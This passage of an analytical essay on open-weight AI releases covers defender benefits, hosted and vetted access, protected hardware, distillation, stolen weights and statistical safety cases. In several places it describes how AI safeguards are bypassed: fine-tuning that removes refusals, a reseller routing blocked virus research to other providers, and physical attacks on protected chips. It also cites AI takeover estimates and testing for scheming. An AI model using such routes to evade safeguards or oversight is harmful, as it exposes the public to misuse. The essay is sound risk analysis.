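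There is good evidence that the models help defenders find flaws. Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave trusted organisations early access to Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai says GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including 1,097 rated medium severity or worse and some that were about 40 years old.

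However, a flaw stays dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it. A review of Anthropic's public ledger, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. The ledger may lag behind actual repairs, but the difference suggests that fixing flaws is the bottleneck. Papadatos argues that attackers also adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

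Early access helps defenders only if it lasts long enough for the fixes to arrive. They had just under five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Z.ai's own delay gave its selected security partners two weeks. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro within two weeks of announcing it. Such a delay may have little to do with safety. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), Lambert's co-host Florian Brand describes a few weeks of exclusive access for the developer as an increasingly common way to launch a model.

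Biology is different because a model can't make people immune to a new disease the way it can patch software. Defences outside the model have to stop an attack before it starts or limit the outbreak afterwards. For example, companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) thinks that much stricter screening could eliminate most of the risk from models that help amateurs make known biological weapons. Such screening would not be enough for models that substantially help to develop new ones.

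Unusually, Greenblatt's essay estimates the total harm as well as the difference between one model and the next. It compares a world with open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs to one in which all models that capable are closed and well protected. It estimates that the first world would have about 100,000 more deaths a year on average, mostly from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. The essay puts Covid-19's death toll at about 30 million, and Greenblatt thinks such open-weight models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would add an average of 30,000 deaths a year, so the estimate of 100,000 requires a larger increase or the possibility of worse pandemics.

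Greenblatt guesses that filtering or unlearning could cut the risk by a factor of two or three. If filtering halved the risk and screening independently removed more than half of the rest, fewer than 25,000 expected deaths a year would remain. These are rough guesses, and the stricter screening did not exist when Greenblatt wrote. A developer that relied on it to justify a release would be counting on a defence that others still had to build.

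### What is openness worth?

A full comparison also has to include the benefits of a release. Thinking Machines argues that every model carries the assumptions and biases of the people who trained it, and that public weights let others inspect and revise them. Studying open models is also largely how researchers learned that refusal training is shallow. Without that work, companies might trust refusals far more than they should.

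Open-weight models can also help with defence where closed ones can't. An organisation can run them on its own machines to search its private code for flaws, and the developer's filters can't block legitimate security work. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend its systems when OpenAI's systems broke into them. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more, which Papadatos calls an overstatement. *when guardrails go wrong* treats the episode as clear evidence that open models make defence easier, but one successful defence can't show whether defenders gain more than attackers overall.

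Release also has a political benefit. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that tight control of advanced models could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies, and that efforts to keep models away from criminals could divert money and attention from upgrading vulnerable systems. These risks are hard to quantify, but leaving them out of the calculation would treat them as zero.

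If a new model adds little danger because similar ones are already public, it may add little benefit for researchers and defenders for the same reason. A release looks best when the model is much more useful than existing ones for ordinary work but no better at causing mass harm, so it matters whether developers can separate these two kinds of ability.

Greenblatt weighs benefits against harms most explicitly. If a life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, 100,000 deaths a year would be an annual loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset that, open weights would have to raise world economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with a closed release of the same model, and Greenblatt doubts that they would.

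The essay nevertheless concludes that such releases would probably do more good than harm, because open weights help outside researchers study how to keep AI under control and make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt puts the chance that AI systems eventually take over at about 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. A year of open release would prevent as many deaths as it caused if it lowered that 20% by only about 0.0012 percentage points, assuming a world population of 8.2 billion.

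Nobody can measure an effect that small. Even its direction is uncertain because, as Greenblatt accepts, open weights could also speed up the development of more powerful AI. Someone who thinks takeover is very unlikely, or that governments and companies will handle it well, should reach the opposite conclusion from the same estimate of deaths. Greenblatt calls these deaths "a large tax in blood" and declines to campaign for such releases, but advises people who worry mainly about takeover not to campaign against them.

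But Greenblatt expects open weights to become harmful overall once models can either copy themselves and survive without human help or substantially speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast. The benefits of open weights would also be much smaller if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

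## Can access be cheap without releasing the weights?

Most people who want a strong, cheap model want its answers, which they can get without its weights. A provider can sell the answers and keep the weights on its own servers, where it can still repair a safeguard or cut off a customer. However, some users lose a lot under this arrangement, and the provider's control can fail.

### What each kind of access offers

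| Kind of access | What the user gains | What the provider can see and stop | Main cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored use | Answers, with no hardware to run | Sees requests and answers; can block them, change the filters or close the account | A fee per token |
| Hosted fine-tuning | A version adapted to the user's own data | Also sees the training data and the altered model; can refuse a job or delete the result | A fee per training token |
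| Vetted access | Fewer blocked requests, and sometimes a stronger model | Also knows who the user is; can withdraw the extra access | Identity checks and waiting |
| Downloadable weights | Privacy, full control and a model that stays the same | Nothing | Hardware, or a fee to any company that hosts the model |

Hosted access is already cheap for most purposes. According to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that its public model, Claude Fable 5.2, reads and $40 per million it writes. A job that reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million would cost $120. The same job on Inkling, a weaker open-weight model, would cost about $23 from its developer, Thinking Machines, and $14 from another host, Baseten, at the prices listed on the comparison site LLM Reference. Because Inkling's weights are public, any company can host it and undercut its developer.

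Running a large model privately costs more unless the machine is heavily used. At November's median rental price, eight of the newest chips, enough to run Kimi K3, would cost about $44 an hour, or $32,000 a month. Private hosting mainly suits organisations with a lot of work for the model or data they can't send elsewhere.

Hosted fine-tuning gives users some of the flexibility of open weights. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private copy of the model, and the customer uses that copy through the provider's servers. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists a price of $0.44 per million tokens for training an 8-billion-parameter model on Tinker, Thinking Machines' service. A clinic could train such a model on 10 million tokens of its own notes for $4.40. Huynh estimates that, for small models, Tinker costs two to four times as much as the computing alone, but the customer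 doesn't have to manage any chips.

A malicious customer can also use hosted fine-tuning to weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes with training data that looks harmless. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an AI agent that inspects the training data, compares the model before and after fine-tuning, and gives each job a risk score. In over 1,400 audits, the agent caught 56.2% of malicious jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 jobs are malicious. The agent would catch about 56 of them and wrongly flag 999 harmless jobs. A review team could check all the flagged jobs, but would miss the other 44 or so malicious ones.

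Vetted access is for people with good reasons to make requests that strict filters would block. Anthropic's public models block most security work, according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), so the company relaxes its filters for people it has checked. *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access. Individual researchers can apply for the lowest with photo identification, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The middle level is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test defences, and review takes two weeks or more. The highest covers critical systems such as power grids, and the US government takes part in those reviews. Members usually have to let Anthropic keep records of what they do, and it can withdraw their access if it sees them break its rules.

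Vetted access grows slowly because checking people takes time. Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations, and Anthropic later announced an expansion to about 200 (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). By comparison, a popular open-weight model can reach more than 200 people in an hour.

Researchers who study how models work internally gain the least from ordinary hosted access. For example, Thinking Machines' *TML Free Research API Tier Terms of Service* forbids users from downloading or fine-tuning the hosted models. A sandbox would help, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) suggests, because researchers could experiment with a model in a controlled environment without taking the weights away.

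### Widening access in steps

In a staged release, a developer starts with a small group it can watch closely and widens access as evidence accumulates. Thinking Machines gives each stage a purpose. Early access lets defenders find and fix flaws, and fine-tuning access lets them build tools that detect attacks. Access to the model's internals lets safety researchers study how it fails. Monitored public use shows what people try to do with the model. The developer can stop at any stage, so the process need not end with public weights.

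The company says it has not yet decided what evidence should justify each step, how much uncertainty to accept, what should halt the process, or how to measure whether society is ready. The table gives examples of evidence that would fit each step.

| Next step | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|
| Vetted defenders | The provider can confirm who its users are and protect the weights from likely thieves |
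| Monitored public use | Outside testers rarely get past the filters, monitoring catches misuse that testers stage, and defenders have fixed the worst flaws the model found |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Audits catch most malicious jobs, and the altered models that testers produce stay below the danger threshold |
| Public weights | The model stays below the threshold after the worst tampering testers can manage, with no filters, monitoring or bans to help |

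Evidence from the earlier stages only partly supports the last step. If few people misuse a monitored model, that may be because the monitoring works, and publishing the weights would remove that monitoring. Hosted fine-tuning is more informative because it shows what people can do when they alter the model, but they can alter it only as the provider's tools allow.

Thinking Machines tried a short staged release in November. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a 594-billion-parameter model that was at first available only through Tinker. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. A week may be enough to finish a set of tests, but it is too short for defenders to build much or for patterns of misuse to become clear. Longer stages have a drawback too because, as the company points out, models improve so quickly that what defenders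 learn from one can soon be out of date.

### Keeping control of weights on someone else's machine

Some organisations can't send their data to a provider. Engineers have looked for ways to run a model on the user's machine without giving the user a usable copy of the weights.

The most developed method uses protected hardware, chips with an area of memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the machine starts, the chip uses this key to sign a record of which software is running. The provider checks the record and then sends a second key, which unlocks the encrypted weights inside the protected memory. The approved software can include a filter that the user can't switch off. The provider can also set the second key to expire, which lets it withdraw access later.

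This slows the model down very little. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues tested Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2024 and found that the protection slowed typical requests by less than 7%, with almost no slowdown for larger models. Companies already use the method commercially with leading models. Since August 2025, Google has offered Gemini on servers in customers' own buildings, using Nvidia's version of this protection.

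The main weakness is that the user has the machine. TEE.fail, an academic paper from October 2025, showed that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could defeat the protection in current Intel and AMD server processors. Nvidia's scheme also depends on such processors. Manufacturers say that their protection doesn't cover such physical attacks, which is reasonable when a cloud company guards the building but leaves a serious gap when the attacker owns the server, because one successful attack could produce an unprotected copy for everyone. The method also needs data-centre chips, and it prevents users from studying or changing the weights.

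Encryption offers less protection without protected hardware, because a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to use them, and the user can then copy them. Only the stored file is protected. Özcan and colleagues mention Deep-Lock, which encrypts individual parameters so that only someone with the key can modify the model. They describe it as early-stage, and it can't stop an authorised user from passing on the key.

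Homomorphic encryption avoids this problem by calculating with encrypted numbers. The answers also come out encrypted, so the provider could decide which ones to decrypt. But the method is extremely slow. THOR, a system from 2024, took about ten minutes to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a model with only 110 million parameters. It encrypted the user's text but not the weights, and encrypting both would take longer. Nobody has shown that the method is practical for a frontier-level model.

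A third approach splits the model. The user's computer runs the first and last layers, and the provider's servers run the rest. The provider never receives the text itself and can end the service by refusing to run its layers. Each new token requires a round trip over the internet, so a 50-millisecond trip would limit the model to 20 tokens a second, however fast the chips are. In 2022 the Petals project ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, across volunteers' computers at about one token a second. Petals showed that a large model can run in pieces, but it didn't test whether splitting protects a model, because BLOOM's weights were already public.

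It is uncertain how well this arrangement protects the user's privacy or the provider's model. Researchers have reconstructed text from the internal activity that the user's computer would send, so the user's text is not fully private. The user can also try to train replacements for the missing layers, which becomes easier as the provider keeps fewer of them. The provider can still check for misuse, however. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes small classifiers called probes that check a model's internal activity for signs of harmful use and add very little delay.

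A stricter kind of splitting, secure multiparty computation, divides every number among several computers so that no single computer can read the weights or the text. In 2023 a system called PUMA used it to run a 7-billion-parameter model at about five minutes per token, so a 500-token answer would take almost 42 hours. Faster methods have followed, but this approach too remains unproven at frontier scale.

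### How safeguards on hosted models fail

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a May 2026 case in which a filter blocked a request for help with research that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a service that gave dozens of scientists covert access from countries where it doesn't sell Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later changed the service to send sensitive requests to other companies' models. Anthropic does not say that the scientists intended harm. In another case, criminals used a stolen customer key for about three weeks.

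So a filter can work even when a ban fails, and an attacker can move to a provider with weaker safeguards. But Anthropic's filter did little to hinder work on toxins in two other biology cases, because it was designed to stop beginners from making known weapons. The same work could have led to medicines, and no filter can reliably detect a scientist's intent. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

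Anthropic caught these cases, so they don't show how much misuse it missed. But it could at least investigate them and improve its safeguards. It also invites others to look for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers found a range of vulnerabilities in its filters, before and after it released the models, and helped the company strengthen the filters.

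### Stolen and leaked weights

Filters don't help if someone steals the weights. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, compared companies' protection against theft using five security levels from the research organisation RAND. Stein-Perlman thought that the models of August 2025 needed level 3, to keep criminal groups out, and that stopping the most capable states would take level 5. Google DeepMind said it had reached level 2, and Stein-Perlman guessed that OpenAI was slightly above that. Anthropic said it was well protected against organised criminals, but its standard didn't cover theft by many insiders. xAI's claim to be secure against criminals seemed "very implausible" to Stein-Perlman. These are one outside critic's judgements, and security may have improved since.

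A stolen closed model might be more dangerous than a typical open-weight model, because its developer can leave dangerous knowledge in the weights and rely on filters to block it. For example, TrustList notes that Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Criminals could also get a model without stealing it themselves, if a state stole it and later sold it or lost control of it.

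Sharing weights only with approved people creates a similar risk. Özcan and colleagues suggest doing this for some advanced models, as the UK Biobank does when it shares medical data with approved researchers. Meta tried it with its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and the weights were circulating publicly about a week later. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. If 200 organisations held a model's weights and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking them each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 87%.

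### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's ability without access to its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, using over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic attributed to Alibaba over 151 million more exchanges that took place between May and July alone. At the peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account. A legitimate company running several AI agents could easily send that many, so volume alone doesn't show that an account is being used for distillation.

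Someone with hosted access to a closed model can use distillation to train a new open-weight one. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. This doesn't show that distillation explains most of K3's ability. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much Chinese AI companies as a whole depend on distillation.

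Blocking dangerous answers may not keep dangerous abilities out of the copy. Anthropic says it found in its own research that distillation can help a model gain abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contain little about either subject. Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses, but the finding is plausible because Kimi K3.1 Pro became much better at writing exploits even after Moonshot had removed security data from its later training.

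Restricting access to the whole model seems to work better. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. However, selling a public version of the same underlying model exposes much of its general ability. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers. If the provider wrongly suspected an honest customer, that customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

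### What is the ability to repair worth?

A hosted safeguard can fail more often than one built into open weights and still leave people exposed for less time. Suppose a hosted filter fails six times a year and the provider takes five days to repair it each time, for a total of 30 days of exposure a year. Suppose also that an open-weight model's safeguard holds for 11 months before someone breaks it and publishes the result. Exposure is about the same in the first year, but after three years it totals 90 days for the hosted model and about 760 for the open-weight one.

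These invented figures hold only if the provider notices each failure. They also measure only days, though one day may be enough to do lasting harm, because a provider can't take back an answer it has already given. Repair therefore helps most when an attacker needs the model for weeks, as in a long hacking campaign, and least when a single piece of information is enough. Theft of the weights can end the provider's control altogether. A 5% chance of theft each year would mean a 14% chance within three years.

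Hosted safeguards also work only as long as the provider keeps running them. A company can loosen its filters to please customers or cut the team that investigates misuse, and outsiders may not find out. Stein-Perlman found it unclear whether some companies always kept their safeguards on. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data needs no such upkeep. It would be useful for closed models too, because anyone who stole one would get a less dangerous model.

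## What argument would justify confidence in a release?

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights may have a filter's error rate, a worst-case test score and an estimate of the cost of circumventing the safeguards. On their own, these numbers don't show how much harm the release would cause. A safety case connects them in an argument that the release is safe enough, and sets out every step so that critics can look for the weakest one.

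The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Industries from healthcare to high-rise building have since adopted them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). Scope is an immediate problem for open weights because the case has to cover use on any machine, with any modification, for as long as copies exist, whereas a company that hosts a model only has to argue about its own service.

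### How the argument fits together

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. The top claim is that deploying the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test that directly, so they break it into narrower claims. One branch runs like this:

1. The model creates no unacceptable risk through known kinds of attack.
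2. It cannot raise a technical person with no security training to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.
3. In tests, it doesn't bring such a person up to an apprentice's score on two sets of hacking puzzles.
4. Those tests brought out the model's full ability.

Each step rests on an assumption. Moving from the first claim to the second assumes that the developer has identified the easiest ways to cause harm, and moving from the second to the third assumes that results on puzzles predict success in real attacks. The template lists these assumptions next to the claims, along with "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might fail. For example, commercial pressure might lead testers to choose tasks the model does badly on, and a hostile state might have better training data than the testers.

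This is an inability case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, contrasts it with a control case, an argument that although the model has a dangerous capability, safeguards keep people from misusing it.

### What the templates assume after release

Even the inability template depends partly on control. Goemans and colleagues separate known kinds of attack from novel ones, which nobody can test for in advance. The developer promises to watch for novel attacks, revise the safety case when they appear, and take the model offline in an emergency. If the weights are public, the developer can still follow security news, but it can't switch the model off or see how people use it. Goemans and colleagues accept that an open release would need more foresight. Feakins and colleagues add that the template gives evidence for its claim about novel attacks without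 arguing why that evidence is enough.

The dependence is much greater in a control case. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, imagine a company that hosts an AI assistant with a dangerous capability. The company pays a red team, people who attack the system to find its weaknesses, to get harmful requests past the safeguards. It records how long they take and converts that time into an estimate of risk:

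R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) d*t*

added risk = R(with the model) − R(without it)

Here *a* is the number of serious attempts to cause harm each year, and *D* is the average harm from a successful one. The function *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. Safeguards reduce risk because attackers spend some of their time getting past them.

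| Claim in the example | Support when the company hosts the model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards stay in place | Nobody outside the company is likely to be able to remove them | Anyone can remove them |
| Bans cost attackers time | Identity checks make new accounts hard to open | There are no accounts |
| Newly found weaknesses get fixed | The company updates the model and filters every 24 hours | Old copies keep the weakness |
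| Risk never stays above the limit | The company can restrict access within a month | The company has no access to restrict |
| The red team is at least as capable as the attackers | The attackers are beginners with less than $30,000 | An expert can do the work and share the result |

In one simulation, risk exceeds the limit three months after someone discovers a way past all the safeguards. A company that can respond within a month would therefore act in time. The developer of an open-weight model could not make use of those three months, though outside defenders might.

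The risk formula still applies, but once someone shares an altered copy, everyone else needs almost no time to get past the safeguards.

### A sample case for open weights

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model trained on filtered data. The developer's top claim might be that, for three years, the release will raise expected deaths from biological weapons by no more than an agreed number per year. The table gives three alternative grounds for that claim, with illustrative numbers.

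| Ground | Tests | Threshold | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the capability even after worst-case training | Several teams each spend up to $1 million on tampering, and give the model search tools and relevant documents. Beginners then use the altered models on harmless laboratory tasks | Beginners succeed at most 5 percentage points more often than with a search engine, at the 95% upper bound, and test scores have stopped rising with spending | Auditors with the weights and the training-data records run their own attacks and repeat the trial |
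| Restoring the capability costs too much | Teams look for the cheapest successful attack, including data, staff and failed runs, and including attacks that start from other public models | For three years, the cost exceeds the budget of the best-equipped person likely to share the result | Outside teams compete in a secure facility for a prize for restoring it more cheaply |
| Outside defences keep the harm acceptable | Investigators place test orders with DNA suppliers, and health agencies rehearse their response to an outbreak | Estimated added harm stays below the limit, counting only defences that already work | Public agencies supply the figures and redo the estimate |

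The most attractive argument for a release is that the model lacks the dangerous capability, because this doesn't require anyone to maintain a defence. But it is hard to prove. Even if about 20% of beginners succeed both with and without the model, a trial needs roughly 350 people per group to rule out a 5-point advantage from using it. The main threat to the argument is that a later training method could bring out more capability than the testers did, so the threshold needs a margin.

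Attacks get cheaper over time, so the cost argument will eventually stop holding, while the weights will remain usable. The developer therefore has to explain what will protect people in the fourth year. If the answer is better screening of DNA orders, the case still depends on defences outside the model.

Clymer and colleagues omit outside defences from their example, but note that their formula can account for them by lowering the chance that an attempt succeeds or the harm each success causes. Suppose there are 20 serious attempts a year, each success kills 10,000 people, and the chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.1% without the model and 0.5% with it. The release then adds 800 expected deaths a year. Screening that stopped 90% of otherwise successful attempts would cut this to 80.

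But the developer doesn't control the screening, and attackers will look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Tse and colleagues say a release is unacceptable when the danger exceeds what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one year or country and not in another, and public weights reach every country.

A developer could combine two imperfect arguments, but both might fail for the same reason. Suppose reviewers see a 20% chance that the inability argument is wrong and a 20% chance that the cost argument is wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 4%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the range when nobody knows how the errors are related, which here is 0% to 20%. The true figure could be near 20%, because a single new fine-tuning method might defeat both arguments. It is better to combine either argument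 with outside defences, such as DNA suppliers' screening, which a new way to train models would not affect.

### What do failed attacks prove?

Much of the evidence in such a case would consist of attacks that didn't work. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If all 60 attempts fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate is 4.9%. If the true rate were 4.9%, 60 failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time. *R-BED* gives the number of failed attempts, with no successes, needed for stricter bounds as 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. These bounds apply only to attacks like the ones tried, so 60 failed attempts at fine-tuning are not evidence about an attack that uses no training.

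A low success rate per attack is not enough to justify confidence in a release when many people will try. Suppose 300 people attack a model independently, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

Tse and colleagues describe four levels of attacker: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources like those of the model's developer. The weakest can run a copy that the strongest have altered, so one success may be enough to give everyone an altered copy. The safety case therefore needs an estimate of the chance that at least one attacker succeeds and shares the result, which may be far higher than the chance that a typical attacker succeeds.

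To keep the chance that any of those 300 people succeeds below 5%, each person's chance would have to be below about 0.017%. Showing that by testing alone would take about 17,500 attempts without a single success. If each serious attempt cost $10,000, the tests would cost about $175 million, which is more than half the $300 million it might cost to train a leading model.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If a team's 60 attempts are six methods tried ten times each, and every repeat of a method gives the same result, they count as only six attempts. The upper bound is then 39%. Attackers also copy each other. If all 300 use the same method and succeed or fail together, the chance of any success is 1%. Nobody knows where between 1% and 95% the true figure would be.

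Developers also count attempts differently. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares developers' reported results. One from OpenAI covers repeated runs of a single task. One from Anthropic counts tasks, with 30 tries at each, and one for Google's Gemini allows 5 to 30 tries depending on difficulty. A reported success rate of 0% proves very little without the number of attempts.

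The quality of an attack can matter more than the number of attempts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of a test's evidence by how much its results differ between dangerous and safe models. Suppose an attack gets harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If reviewers start with a 50% estimate that a model is dangerous, one failed attack should lower it to 10%. By Kaur's calculation, that failed attack provides about as much evidence as 4,400 harmless answers on an ordinary benchmark on which even a dangerous model fails only one question in 1,000.

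An attack that produces apparently harmful results from 90% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones can't help testers tell them apart. If an attack works on 20% of dangerous models and no safe ones, its failure is only weak evidence of safety, lowering the estimated probability that a model is dangerous from 50% to 44%. Testers therefore have to show that their attacks work on models known to have a hidden ability, such as password-locked ones, before anyone relies on a failed attack.

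### Evidence that nobody can produce yet

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, covering training data, training methods, tampering tests, staged release and ways to trace models after release. Several of these problems leave gaps in the sample case.

The inability argument depends on the worst result that any affordable attack could produce. Most research on tamper resistance has tested only fine-tuning, although merging or compressing models can also weaken safeguards. Fine-tuning alone allows more combinations of data and settings than anyone could test, and nobody knows in general which ones a tester can safely skip. A team can report which attacks it tried, but not what share of the possible attacks they represent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise says it is unclear how to estimate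 worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering.

Filtering the training data doesn't prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because researchers can't yet predict which abilities it will develop from harmless data. Casper and colleagues also knew of no direct test of whether a large model is worse at using documents about a subject when it has no prior knowledge of that subject. Human experts search their own subject better than beginners do, so the same may be true of models.

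Researchers have no agreed unit for assessing the argument that attacks would take too many resources. Studies measure attacks in steps, tokens, computing or effort, so their results are hard to compare. Nobody has established how hard it would be to obtain suitable training data, either.

The argument from outside defences depends on knowing how people use open-weight models, which developers can't observe directly. Methods for tracing altered copies exist, but people can evade them with some effort. Without better information, any estimate of the number of attempts in the risk formula is mostly guesswork.

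These gaps matter less for a weak model. If several competent teams attack a model and it stays far below the danger threshold, only a much better attack that they all missed would change the conclusion. If the model is just below the threshold, a modestly better attack could push it over, and no test available today can rule that out.

### Who should check the case?

A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to find its own argument convincing. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that simply approve a decision someone has already made. They also discuss Ryan Greenblatt's related objection that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. Similarly, an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering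 decisions made from the start as well as successful test flights.

This advice is especially useful for open weights, because the developer can't enforce decisions made after release. A reviewer who first sees the model a week before publication can't improve its training data, so the review should begin with the plan for filtering that data, before the expensive training run.

Reviewers also need more than chat access to the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* names two measures as among the most important: careful selection of training data, to reduce the risk, and audits with full access to the model, to measure it. With full access, auditors can alter the weights as an attacker would. The institute also offers developers a checklist for summarising how they managed a release, but warns that no current method gives hard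 guarantees.

Thinking Machines relied partly on outside testers for its Inkling models. FAR.AI tested them for help with hacking and weapons, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. But the company itself ran the fine-tuning study that was its main evidence about what the models could do without safeguards. Publishing such a study was unusual. When Casper and colleagues wrote, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release.

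Independence also depends on incentives. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the company pays its red team well for breaking the safeguards, and the team members own no company shares. Whoever reviews the whole case would need similar protection and the power to delay the release.

### How much risk is acceptable, and who decides?

A safety case can show that risk is below a limit, but not that the limit is right. Goemans and colleagues treat the limit as a value judgement for someone else to make, with the model's benefits already taken into account. At present, developers mostly set their own limits. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, and that outsiders can't check whether companies follow their own safety rules.

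The developer gains most directly from a release, but people who never chose to use the model share the risk, which is a good reason for a public authority to set the limit on that risk. The work could be divided as it is in British safety regulation, where the regulator sets the goal and the company argues that its design meets it, with some freedom over how. For public weights, this would work best if several countries agreed on a limit, because a strict limit in one country doesn't stop people there from downloading a model published in another.

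The limit should also apply to the combined risk from all releases. If each release is allowed to add up to 50 expected deaths a year, 20 releases could add up to 1,000. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold.

Some researchers worry that safety tests can also be too cautious. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for certifying AI systems, warns that cautious bounds may force developers to abandon models that are safe enough. The paper's own bound, Hoeffding's inequality, would put the upper limit on the attack success rate at 15.8% after 60 failed attacks, compared with 4.9% from the exact formula. Clymer and colleagues similarly warn that overly conservative tests would amount to "crying wolf".

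*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights may undermine safety, and that open models are held to a double standard. Researchers have removed safeguards by fine-tuning open models, and have done the same to closed models through the fine-tuning services that companies sell. This is a fair objection to treating closed models as automatically safe. The two kinds of release still aren't equivalent, because a company can close a fine-tuning account but can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

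The critics are right that near-certainty is an impossible standard. If developers had to show 17,500 attack attempts without a single success before publishing a model, they would publish none, and hospitals, researchers and defenders would lose useful models that pose little danger. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests using the least burdensome test that gives enough information. For a model much less capable than those already public, that could be a simple comparison with them. Tse and colleagues also recommend lighter checks in that case.

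How much doubt to accept should depend on what happens if the argument is wrong. A 5% chance of error may be tolerable if the result would be somewhat more fraud, but not if it would be a pandemic. *R-BED* rejects the idea that a small expected value can ever make an irreversible harm acceptable. Taken literally, that would rule out almost any capable model, since the chance of such harm is never exactly zero. A more workable rule is to give extra weight to mistakes that nobody can correct. A developer that wrongly holds back a model can still publish it six months later, losing six months of benefits, but it can't take back a model it has already published.

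## Can that assurance be reached before it is needed?

Filtering data, attacking a finished model and having outsiders repeat the tests all take time. One argument holds that developers won't have enough of it. It has five premises:

1. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by only a few months.
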